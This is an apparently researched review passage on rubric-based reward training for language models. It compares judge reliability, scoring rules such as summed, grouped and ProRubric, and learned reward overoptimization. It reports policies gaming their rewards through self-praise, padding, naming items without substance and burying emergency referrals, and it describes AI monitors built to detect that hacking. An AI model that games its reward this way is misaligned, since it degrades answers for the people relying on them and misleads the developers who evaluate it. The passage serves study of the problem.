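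The case against the weak judge is stronger because both the experts and HealthBench support it. The comparison with experts may understate the weak judge's faults, since the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either judge.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 judges with human labels, one criterion at a time, on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents averaging 49,400. Each score averaged accuracy on met criteria and accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing would earn 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports (94.7) and GPT-5.4 on the coding records (89.4), while the human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9 on the reports but 77.1 on the coding records, so a judge that works well on short medical answers may be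 much less reliable on an agent's work.

One of the judges' main errors was again to pass responses that only partly met a criterion. In one example, adapted from a real case, a hidden instruction told a coding assistant never to reveal secrets or mention the rule itself. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but explained the rule to the user. The criterion required the assistant to avoid revealing its hidden instructions, but the judge passed it because it had protected the key. Judges also erred by adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, so the reported scores may overstate judges' accuracy on rubrics with many such criteria.

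Their results give some support to relying on a unanimous panel. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are identical or closely related to members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, and their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. If all three reject a criterion, the cause is therefore less likely to be one model's quirk.

Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right. In an experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified the wording of rubrics without seeing any human labels. Five judges then agreed more often with each other, but no more often with people. A single judge can also be consistent without being correct. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs, but a judge that always passes responses meeting only half of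 a compound criterion would be just as consistent.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once. Their margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so another run could give somewhat different rates. The difference between the weak and strong judges is large and appears in both subjects, so it is less likely to be luck. The small changes over time under the strong judge could easily be noise.

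### The same rubrics with five judges

Changing the judge can change what a policy learns even if the rubric stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges, using the medical and scientific rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the five policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Choosing a different judge changed the score by up to 0.043, slightly more than the 0.039 gained from training with the worst judge.

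Some judges also rewarded length much more than others. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached a 4,000-character limit in 97% of its answers, compared with 16% for the policy trained with a small Gemini model and 4% for the untrained policy. On a test that cut answers off near that limit, the GPT-OSS-120B policy scored 0.208, worse than the untrained policy's 0.266. With a limit eight times higher, it scored within the range of the other four, so the shorter limit probably explains most of the deficit.

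Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong judge and had it mark each criterion separately, while Liu and colleagues had their judges give a single rating for the whole list. A model may do one task well and the other badly, so a developer can't assume that a judge that does well on single criteria will give good overall ratings.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

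A panel of three large models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. The policy first writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those responses with the rubric and without it:

gap = average per token of [ log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and rubric) ]

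The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. A gap of −0.2 means removing the rubric makes each token about 82% as probable on average. If training teaches the policy to meet the rubric's criteria, the policy should start writing such responses without the rubric, and the gap should move toward zero.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until partway through training, then leveled off or widened. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, while the weak judge's reward was still rising. The gap therefore shows when a policy stops getting better at meeting the rubric, but not which criterion or error is responsible.

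The measure depends on the policy responding well when it can see the rubric. It did here, as even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when shown the rubric, about twice what any trained version scored without it. But the measure's standard is a response written to satisfy the rubric, so the gap can't be used to detect faults in the rubric itself, such as its omission of qualities that Mahmoud and colleagues found the policies losing even under the strong judge.

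Stopping training at the right time also gained little in these experiments. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the version with the highest training reward had a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, across three policy sizes. The version chosen by the gap was at most 0.13% below. Continuing to train with a bad judge mostly wasted effort, at least as measured by the panel's rubric reward.

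### Planted biases

An auditor of an ordinary judge doesn't know which errors there are to find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting one, as in a blind audit. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response:

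training reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b, where b = 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of four features on medical prompts and on instruction-following prompts, for eight runs in all. The features were particular words, a polite closing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. The rubrics never mentioned them. The bonus is large relative to the rubric score, which runs from 0 to 1.

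The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. Wang and colleagues counted hacking as starting at the step where the bonus had added about 0.1 to the average reward and the feature was appearing regularly in top-scoring responses. That step ranged from 68, for polite closings on medical prompts, to 478, for self-praise on instruction-following prompts. Hacking started earliest with features that were about as common in good responses as in bad ones early in training, and latest with self-praise, which was more typical of bad responses. If this holds for natural biases, policies will be quickest to exploit the ones that look most like ordinary good writing, and auditors are least likely to suspect those.

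Hacking sometimes made the policy worse than before training. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, but the self-praising policy scored 36.1. A general benchmark didn't always show the damage. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare responses, the self-praising policy trained on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to the same habits that the bonus rewarded.

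They then tested whether AI systems could detect the hacking from training records that contained the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics but not the separate bonus. Their own detection agent compared early and late responses, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it had spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents running on Claude models also found all six but misdated its start by about 45 to 70 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, missed three of the six, and showing them the scores did not help.

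Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it. In the run that rewarded polite closings, the best agent instead reported that the policy was padding its responses with commentary about the responses themselves, so a developer who relied on that report might fix the wrong fault.

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, so the rate of false alarms on runs without hacking is unknown. Each run had a single planted feature that a program could count. A policy that learns to meet only half of each compound criterion leaves no telltale phrase, so the agent's success is weak evidence that it would notice such a policy.

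### What an auditor has to read besides the rubric

Someone could have read every rubric in these experiments without finding any of the judges' errors. The compound criteria correctly required both parts, but the judge accepted responses that met only one. An auditor needs the judge's prompt and its verdicts on responses from the policy in training to find such errors. Verdicts from before training aren't enough, because the policy will later write more of the responses that the judge gets wrong.

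When the judge marks each criterion separately, the training code can store those verdicts. An auditor can then pick criteria that the judge has newly credited and check whether the responses meet them. If the panel was right, about two in three such credits were wrong by the end of the medical run with the weak judge. The strong judge's lowest error rate was 15%, at which a random sample of 20 credits would still have about a 96% chance of containing at least one error. A specialist could check 20 in an afternoon. Each error comes with a criterion, a response and usually the judge's explanation, so a developer can reword the criterion or replace the judge and run the new version on the stored responses.

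Learned preference scores and whole-list ratings leave no such record. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest policies from whole-list ratings, so a developer may have to choose between a somewhat better policy and a judge whose mistakes people can locate.

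## Training experiments on qualities the rubric leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate judge would reward only what the rubric lists. To learn what happens to the qualities it leaves out, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same judges compare responses twice, once with the rubric and once without.

The three models in the reference panel compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these (70%), the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

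In the comparison without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The table shows the averages, with changes computed before rounding.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
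| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The losses on unlisted qualities fit the earlier definition of displacement. Each of the three judges found the gain in completeness and the losses in correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

The judges in the second comparison also had written criteria, though more general ones. Their instructions named the five qualities and said that a response listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one, so a policy that writes long lists was likely to lose. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so we don't know whether people would have preferred the untrained model as often as the judges did.

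Using a stronger judge during training reduced the loss in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Judge error therefore seems to explain more than half of the drop under the weak judge in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. However, the science policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

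### What most criteria check

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rest of the loss comes from the kind of criteria rubrics contain. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts by what they check. *Presence criteria*, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight went to specific statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy, and smaller shares went to lists of items, style and safety disclaimers. *Absence criteria*, which check that the content is correct or forbid something, carried 8.6%.

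An answer's possible faults are harder to list in a rubric than its required contents. For example, a rubric writer can name the facts that a good answer about ibuprofen should include, but not every way the answer might mislead, ramble or sound too certain. The policy therefore gets more reward for adding relevant material than for removing bad material.

The trained policy behaved as this account predicts. It met 42.5% of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its rate on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can often meet with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

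Longer answers also contained more false statements. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The judges scored correctness by counting errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer would score worse even if its claims were just as reliable. Much of the drop in correctness may therefore come from the policy making more claims, though the additional false claims still matter to readers who act on them.

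All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy on rubrics with more absence criteria. They say they haven't established a cause and suggest adding negative criteria or changing the weights as a next step.

One of Mahmoud and colleagues' supporting results is also weaker than it looks. On HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the same policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. They describe the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy had trained on the original rubrics, and the judges who rated its overall quality on HealthBench saw no rubric, so that balance couldn't have affected their ratings. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew by a factor of only 1.7 on these prompts, compared with 2.8 on the original prompts.

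An experiment that changes the reward gives better evidence of a cause. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rubric reward as measuring recall, the share of the wanted content that a response contains, but not precision, the share of the response that is wanted. The paper's reward, FORK, adds precision by requiring each unit of the response to be both necessary, as measured with the rubric, and factually correct, as judged by a separate grader.

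A policy trained on recall alone beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons on one set of medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. With precision added, the figures rose to 68.0% and 74.1%, while rubric coverage stayed about the same. Leaving out these checks therefore seems to have caused much of the damage, although FORK adds two of them at once and these results don't separate their effects.

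### The same criteria, combined differently

Mahmoud and colleagues computed rewards by adding up points, which is how most rubric rewards are computed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to this addition, because a response that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points on other criteria.

Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Six concern triage (how urgently the person needs care and where to get it), and four concern general advice. Answer X meets every criterion except the one that requires an emergency referral. Answer Y meets all six triage criteria but only one of the other four.

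| Scoring rule | Answer X | Answer Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the criteria | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Give a group its points only if all its criteria hold | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Summing favors X, the answer that fails to send the person to a hospital. Under the grouped rule, X loses all six triage points and Y wins, although the criteria and verdicts are the same. A developer could also make Y win by giving the emergency referral more than three times the weight of the other criteria, but would have to know in advance that this criterion needed the extra weight.

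Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make the related point that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same sum. In the example, X would tie with an answer that gave the referral and left out only a reminder to rest. Their alternative to summing treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence of a response's overall quality. It raised the average criterion score across four benchmarks by 1.7 points, but that score doesn't measure qualities the rubric leaves out.

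Grouping also changes which criteria are worth learning. If verdicts on different criteria are independent, the gain in expected reward per unit increase in the probability of meeting criterion i is

summed: w_i / W

grouped: (w_group / W) · (probability that all the other criteria in the group hold)

Here W is the total weight. In the example, every criterion is worth 0.1 under summing, however easy it is. Under grouping, a triage criterion is worth 0.6 × 0.5⁵ = 0.02 if the policy meets each of the other five half the time, and 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.35 if it meets each of them nine times in ten. An easy criterion therefore adds little to the expected reward when the policy usually fails the rest of the group. However, grouping gives little guidance to a policy that is far from completing any group. When the researchers merged each medical rubric into a single group, every response received the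 same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled responses, so the policy could learn nothing from those sets.

### What grouping recovered

For the medical experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues had also used. They trained the main versions three times each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not scored responses during training, scored the trained models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The *coverage* score used the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble a training rubric. The *appropriateness* score used 34 criteria that reflect a consensus of physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

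Training with ordinary summed scoring raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion requires that the response not bury the emergency referral in verbose text.

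In repeat runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. To stop before the harm began, as some of the formal models suggest, a developer would have had to stop almost immediately.

Letting the policy write longer answers appears to have hurt the qualities the rubric leaves out rather than protecting them, and the extra text itself seems to have caused much of the harm.

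The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
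| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

In the grouped version, the criteria kept their original wording, and the judge decided whether a response met every criterion in a group. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that summed scoring had lost. ProRubric, the paper's full method, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four paragraphs, on recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

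The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, because shorter answers recovered only 1.1 points. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The experiment shows that shortening very long answers doesn't help much if they remain long, but it can't rule out a larger benefit from answers near the original length. In other runs, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought the summed policy's answers down to 4,100 characters and its appropriateness up to 49.3, although the policy had learned little.

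The test of new weights was also limited. Among other changes, it tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria. In the chest-pain example, tripling the referral's weight would only produce a tie. A larger increase might work better, but it would make the reward depend heavily on the judge's verdict on a single criterion.

### Testing the incentive before training

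A developer can see part of this problem without training a policy. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases in ways that resembled the habits of trained policies, then recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Summed | Grouped | Whole-list rating | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
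| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unjustified high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A harmless paraphrase moved every reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. The summed reward clearly rose when an answer added the name of a drug or disease. It barely fell when an answer included a dangerous test or lost its most important advice, so an answer that lost that advice but gained a name scored higher than the original.

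Grouping removed the reward for names but barely penalized the deletion of key advice. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation, since the grouped rule works in the chest-pain example by penalizing a missing referral. Perhaps the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and had no points left to lose there. The edits support a narrower claim, that summed scores reward easy additions and grouping mostly removes that reward.

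The whole-list rating fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended an unjustified test, although according to the paper no criterion forbade one. The judge evidently applied medical standards that weren't on the list as well as those that were, so the strong result for whole-list scoring doesn't isolate the effect of combining criteria differently. Grouping the original wording tests that effect more cleanly, and it recovered about a third of the loss.

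### How far each explanation goes

Besides grouping criteria, ProRubric ends each paragraph with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers added these clauses because no criterion in the original rubrics ruled out burying a decision in extra material, so a response could do that and still satisfy every group. Tian and colleagues' veto for confirmed pitfalls is similar. Appropriateness fell from 36.8 to 34.5 when the researchers removed most of the failure clauses, but a difference this small could be variation between training runs.

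Adding one fixed criterion to every rubric was simpler and had a larger effect. The criterion required the response to answer the question asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under summed scoring, it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Added to ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall in either case.

The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it closely matches what the physicians' criteria check. That match makes the result more informative about what happens to qualities the rubric leaves out. Appropriateness fell when the rubric didn't cover it and partly recovered after a criterion for it was added. The gain might have been larger with a better judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training judge's rejections on this criterion and found 52% of those on the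 untrained model's answers unwarranted.

Incomplete lists and summed scoring both seem to contribute to the loss, and neither is likely to explain all of it. Grouping alone recovered 32% of the loss, the new criterion alone recovered 29%, and ProRubric with the new criterion recovered 61%. These figures are a rough guide at best because they come from one model, one subject and one set of rubrics.

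DeepSeek-V4-Pro still rated every policy trained on a rubric reward in these medical experiments as less appropriate than the untrained model. A ProRubric policy with a strong drift penalty came closest, scoring 53.6 for appropriateness, but its coverage rose by less than two points. A weaker penalty gave a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5. ProRubric still rewards added material when it completes another group, and without a drift penalty, its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

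The loss also appeared under other judges, but its size varied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, the summed policy at 14.4 and the grouped one at 22.4. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, showed a much smaller loss, from 78.0 to 69.8. It scored one version of ProRubric, with partial credit within groups, at 78.7, slightly above the untrained model. In several comparisons it also favored the policy with longer answers. A developer who evaluates a policy with a close relative of the training judge may therefore miss much of the damage.

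The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' labels on existing HealthBench responses. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. This supports using the model as a judge, although the responses in this test didn't come from the trained policies.

The versions that better preserved appropriateness gave an overseer less detail. When a judge returns one verdict per group, the overseer can see that the triage section failed, but not which of its six requirements was missing. Code could apply the same all-or-nothing rule to ten separate verdicts and keep the full record, but any mistaken rejection would then fail an entire group.

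### Where the loss is smaller or absent

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, general dialogue and writing. To compare results across these subjects, they scored responses to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria. A response had to address the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid redundant material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with summed scoring | Change with ProRubric |
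| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical rubrics gave the most reward for merely naming an item. Science criteria often required an actual derivation, and 195 of 300 attempts to earn credit by naming something left the reward unchanged. The science policy had to add real content, which made its answers more complete but less focused. On a subset of the science prompts, it addressed the main request slightly more often than before but avoided redundancy less often, by about 35 percentage points.

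The judges disagreed about whether this makes the science answers worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 151 and the trained policy's in 15, with no consistent winner in the rest. A researcher collecting material may want the longer answer, while a student with one question may want the shorter one. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy in most comparisons, even though it scored lower on the general criteria.

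In writing, the judges agreed that training helped. The trained policy won 292 of 300 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 266 of those judged by GPT-5.6-luna. The edit tests would have led a developer to expect training to make the writing worse. Adding unrequested material raised the summed writing reward by 18.9 points, nearly as much as it raised the medical reward, and worsened the redundancy score more in writing than in any other subject.

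The researchers did not explain the improvement. They suggested that a writing policy might work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end, but placement made little difference when they compared the two approaches with similar amounts of text.

Another possible explanation is that the untrained model was weakest in writing, so its scores there had the most room to rise and the least room to fall. This would fit Neth's result that an incomplete reward does more harm to a well-rounded starting point than to a poor one. The task probably matters too, since extra detail can improve a story but may delay a worried parent in finding out whether to call a doctor. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it covers only four subjects, whose rubrics also differ in length and style.

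### Benchmarks that would miss the loss

*Rubric Dropout* shows how the loss can develop over a longer run. It trained policies with a weak judge, then used a stronger judge to grade their answers on benchmarks with different rubrics. On HealthBench's harder prompts, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% late in training. In science, the score fell from 67.5% to about 46%, and by then the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The weak judge's errors probably caused part of this decline, so it does not isolate the effect of what the rubrics omitted.

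Randomly ignoring about half of each rubric's criteria at every training step raised the late averages to 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science. The researchers think this helps because no shortcut earns a reward every time. The method can spread rewards more widely among the listed qualities, but it can't directly reward an unlisted one because every criterion it uses comes from the full rubric. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most, averaged 27.0% in medicine, slightly worse than ordinary training.

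Several studies report no loss on measures outside the rubric. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained on science rubrics improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. In *Autorubric*, a policy trained on instruction-following rubrics for a short run of 50 steps held steady or improved on eight of nine instruction types in a separate benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Mehta and colleagues report that gains from expert-written rubrics carried over to other tasks.

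These results are compatible with displacement because multiple-choice benchmark scores don't fall when answers are tedious or badly suited to the reader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the summed science policy rose from 41.1 to 44.7 on GPQA-Diamond but lost 11.2 points on the four general criteria. A developer who tested only its knowledge would have concluded that training on the rubric had done no harm.

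Separate measures make such trade-offs easier to see. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), on false statements in long answers, tracks whether the response is fully supported, how much of the required information it covers, and how many factual claims it attempts. A policy that avoids errors by saying almost nothing would score well on support but poorly on coverage and number of claims. One that pads its answers with unsupported claims would attempt many claims and score poorly on support.

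In a medical experiment without reinforcement learning, ProRubric trained the same starting model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3. Picking the best of six optimizes for the rubric score far less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, so it is less likely to exploit the rubric's gaps. That may be why this use of rubrics did no visible harm to appropriateness. However, the model also learned from whatever else was good in those answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the rubric this way. Outside medical advice, imitation lowered the model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1 to 36.0.

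## Whether a learned score protects what a list leaves out

The losses in medical advice count against rubrics only if another kind of reward would have avoided them. The usual alternative is a learned preference score, because annotators who compare whole responses can react to qualities that nobody wrote down. A score fitted to their choices may still fail to protect those qualities in training. Researchers have tested whether it protects them much less than they have tested whether lists are incomplete.

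### Optimizing a learned score too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimized further against a learned score. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the annotators. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against those models, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

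The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one to keep. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β brings the decline sooner. In the formulas, the gain peaks at distance d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at twice the peak's distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

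Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Penalizing drift from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point on the smaller model's score would still mean an average gain of half a point in the gold score. The errors must have been of another kind, such as ones that grow as responses become less like those in the training pairs.

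This result is a serious problem for the claim that learned scores protect unlisted qualities. The gold model's choices reflected everything it rewarded, and it labeled every pair correctly, yet the scores fitted to those choices didn't protect what it rewarded under heavy optimization. However, the gold model was also a learned score, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated the responses.

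Later work found the same pattern in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that combining several reward models, averaging their weights or constraining the policy can reduce the problem. Refitting the reward model to new feedback slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

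An imperfect reward doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a score that is too high by the same amount for every response. Such a score still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Whether errors do harm depends on how they relate to the responses that training favors. *Rubric Dropout* showed that rubric rewards can also produce the rise and fall, so that pattern alone is no reason to prefer either kind of reward.

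### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical account of which errors matter. They place every response the starting policy might write on a scale of true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), spread evenly. The reward uses the same scale but may put responses in the wrong order. Optimal training with a drift penalty of β multiplies the probability of a response with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). If q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u, the trained policy's average quality is

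∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

At β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth by score and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. Mistakes about poor responses therefore hardly matter. The formula gives these chances of beating a random response from the starting policy:

| Drift penalty β | Correct order | Best half in reverse order | Worst half in reverse order |
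| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 55% | 95% |

When the reward reverses the order of the best half, quality rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, much like Gao and colleagues' curve. Reversing the order of the worst half barely lowers quality.

The theorem assumes that two responses of equal true quality always get equal scores, which excludes the kind of error most relevant to unlisted qualities. A rubric that omits warmth violates this assumption because it scores a thorough, cold letter above an equally good letter that is warmer but less thorough. The theorem shows where ranking errors do the most damage, but not whether a list or a learned score produces more of them.

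### The same policy trained on both rewards

Chen and colleagues call single-number rewards structurally inadequate and present rubrics as the remedy. One result they cite in support is that any finite, fixed list of criteria completely fails to capture some possible true reward. This is a limit of lists, so it hardly shows that they are better than learned scores. A more useful test is to train the same policy with each kind of reward and compare the results.

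Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B-Base on about 5,000 medical prompts. For the learned score, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base for a reward model and trained it on pairs of responses that GPT-4.1 had labeled. One set of pairs came from the policy and another from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. For the rubric reward, GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

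The better rubrics also drew on comparisons. GPT-4.1 identified how two strong responses differed and revised the rubric to reflect the difference. In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 out of 20, but only one called for urgent imaging. After GPT-4.1 added a criterion for imaging and made other changes, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

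The researchers tested the policies on HealthBench. They also had GPT-4.1 choose, without a rubric, between each policy's answers and Qwen3-8B's. The untrained policy scored 0.172 on HealthBench and won 10.8% of the comparisons.

| Reward | Win rate without a rubric | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned score, pairs from the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Learned score, pairs from Gemini | 22.4% | 0.280 |
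| Learned score, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four strong, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The plain rubric and the learned score from the policy's own pairs did about equally well on HealthBench, but the learned score's win rate was five points higher in comparisons without a rubric. The learned score may have preserved something the rubric missed, or the policy may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences, since GPT-4.1 both labeled the preference pairs and judged the final comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the pairs from Gemini, that the reward model had picked up superficial features, because adding those pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score.

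The best rubric beat the best learned score by 3.7 points, but with 1,000 test prompts the margin of error is about four points. The two rewards were also built from different information, since the reward model learned from at most two pairs per prompt while the best rubrics drew on responses from 16 leading models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million examples.

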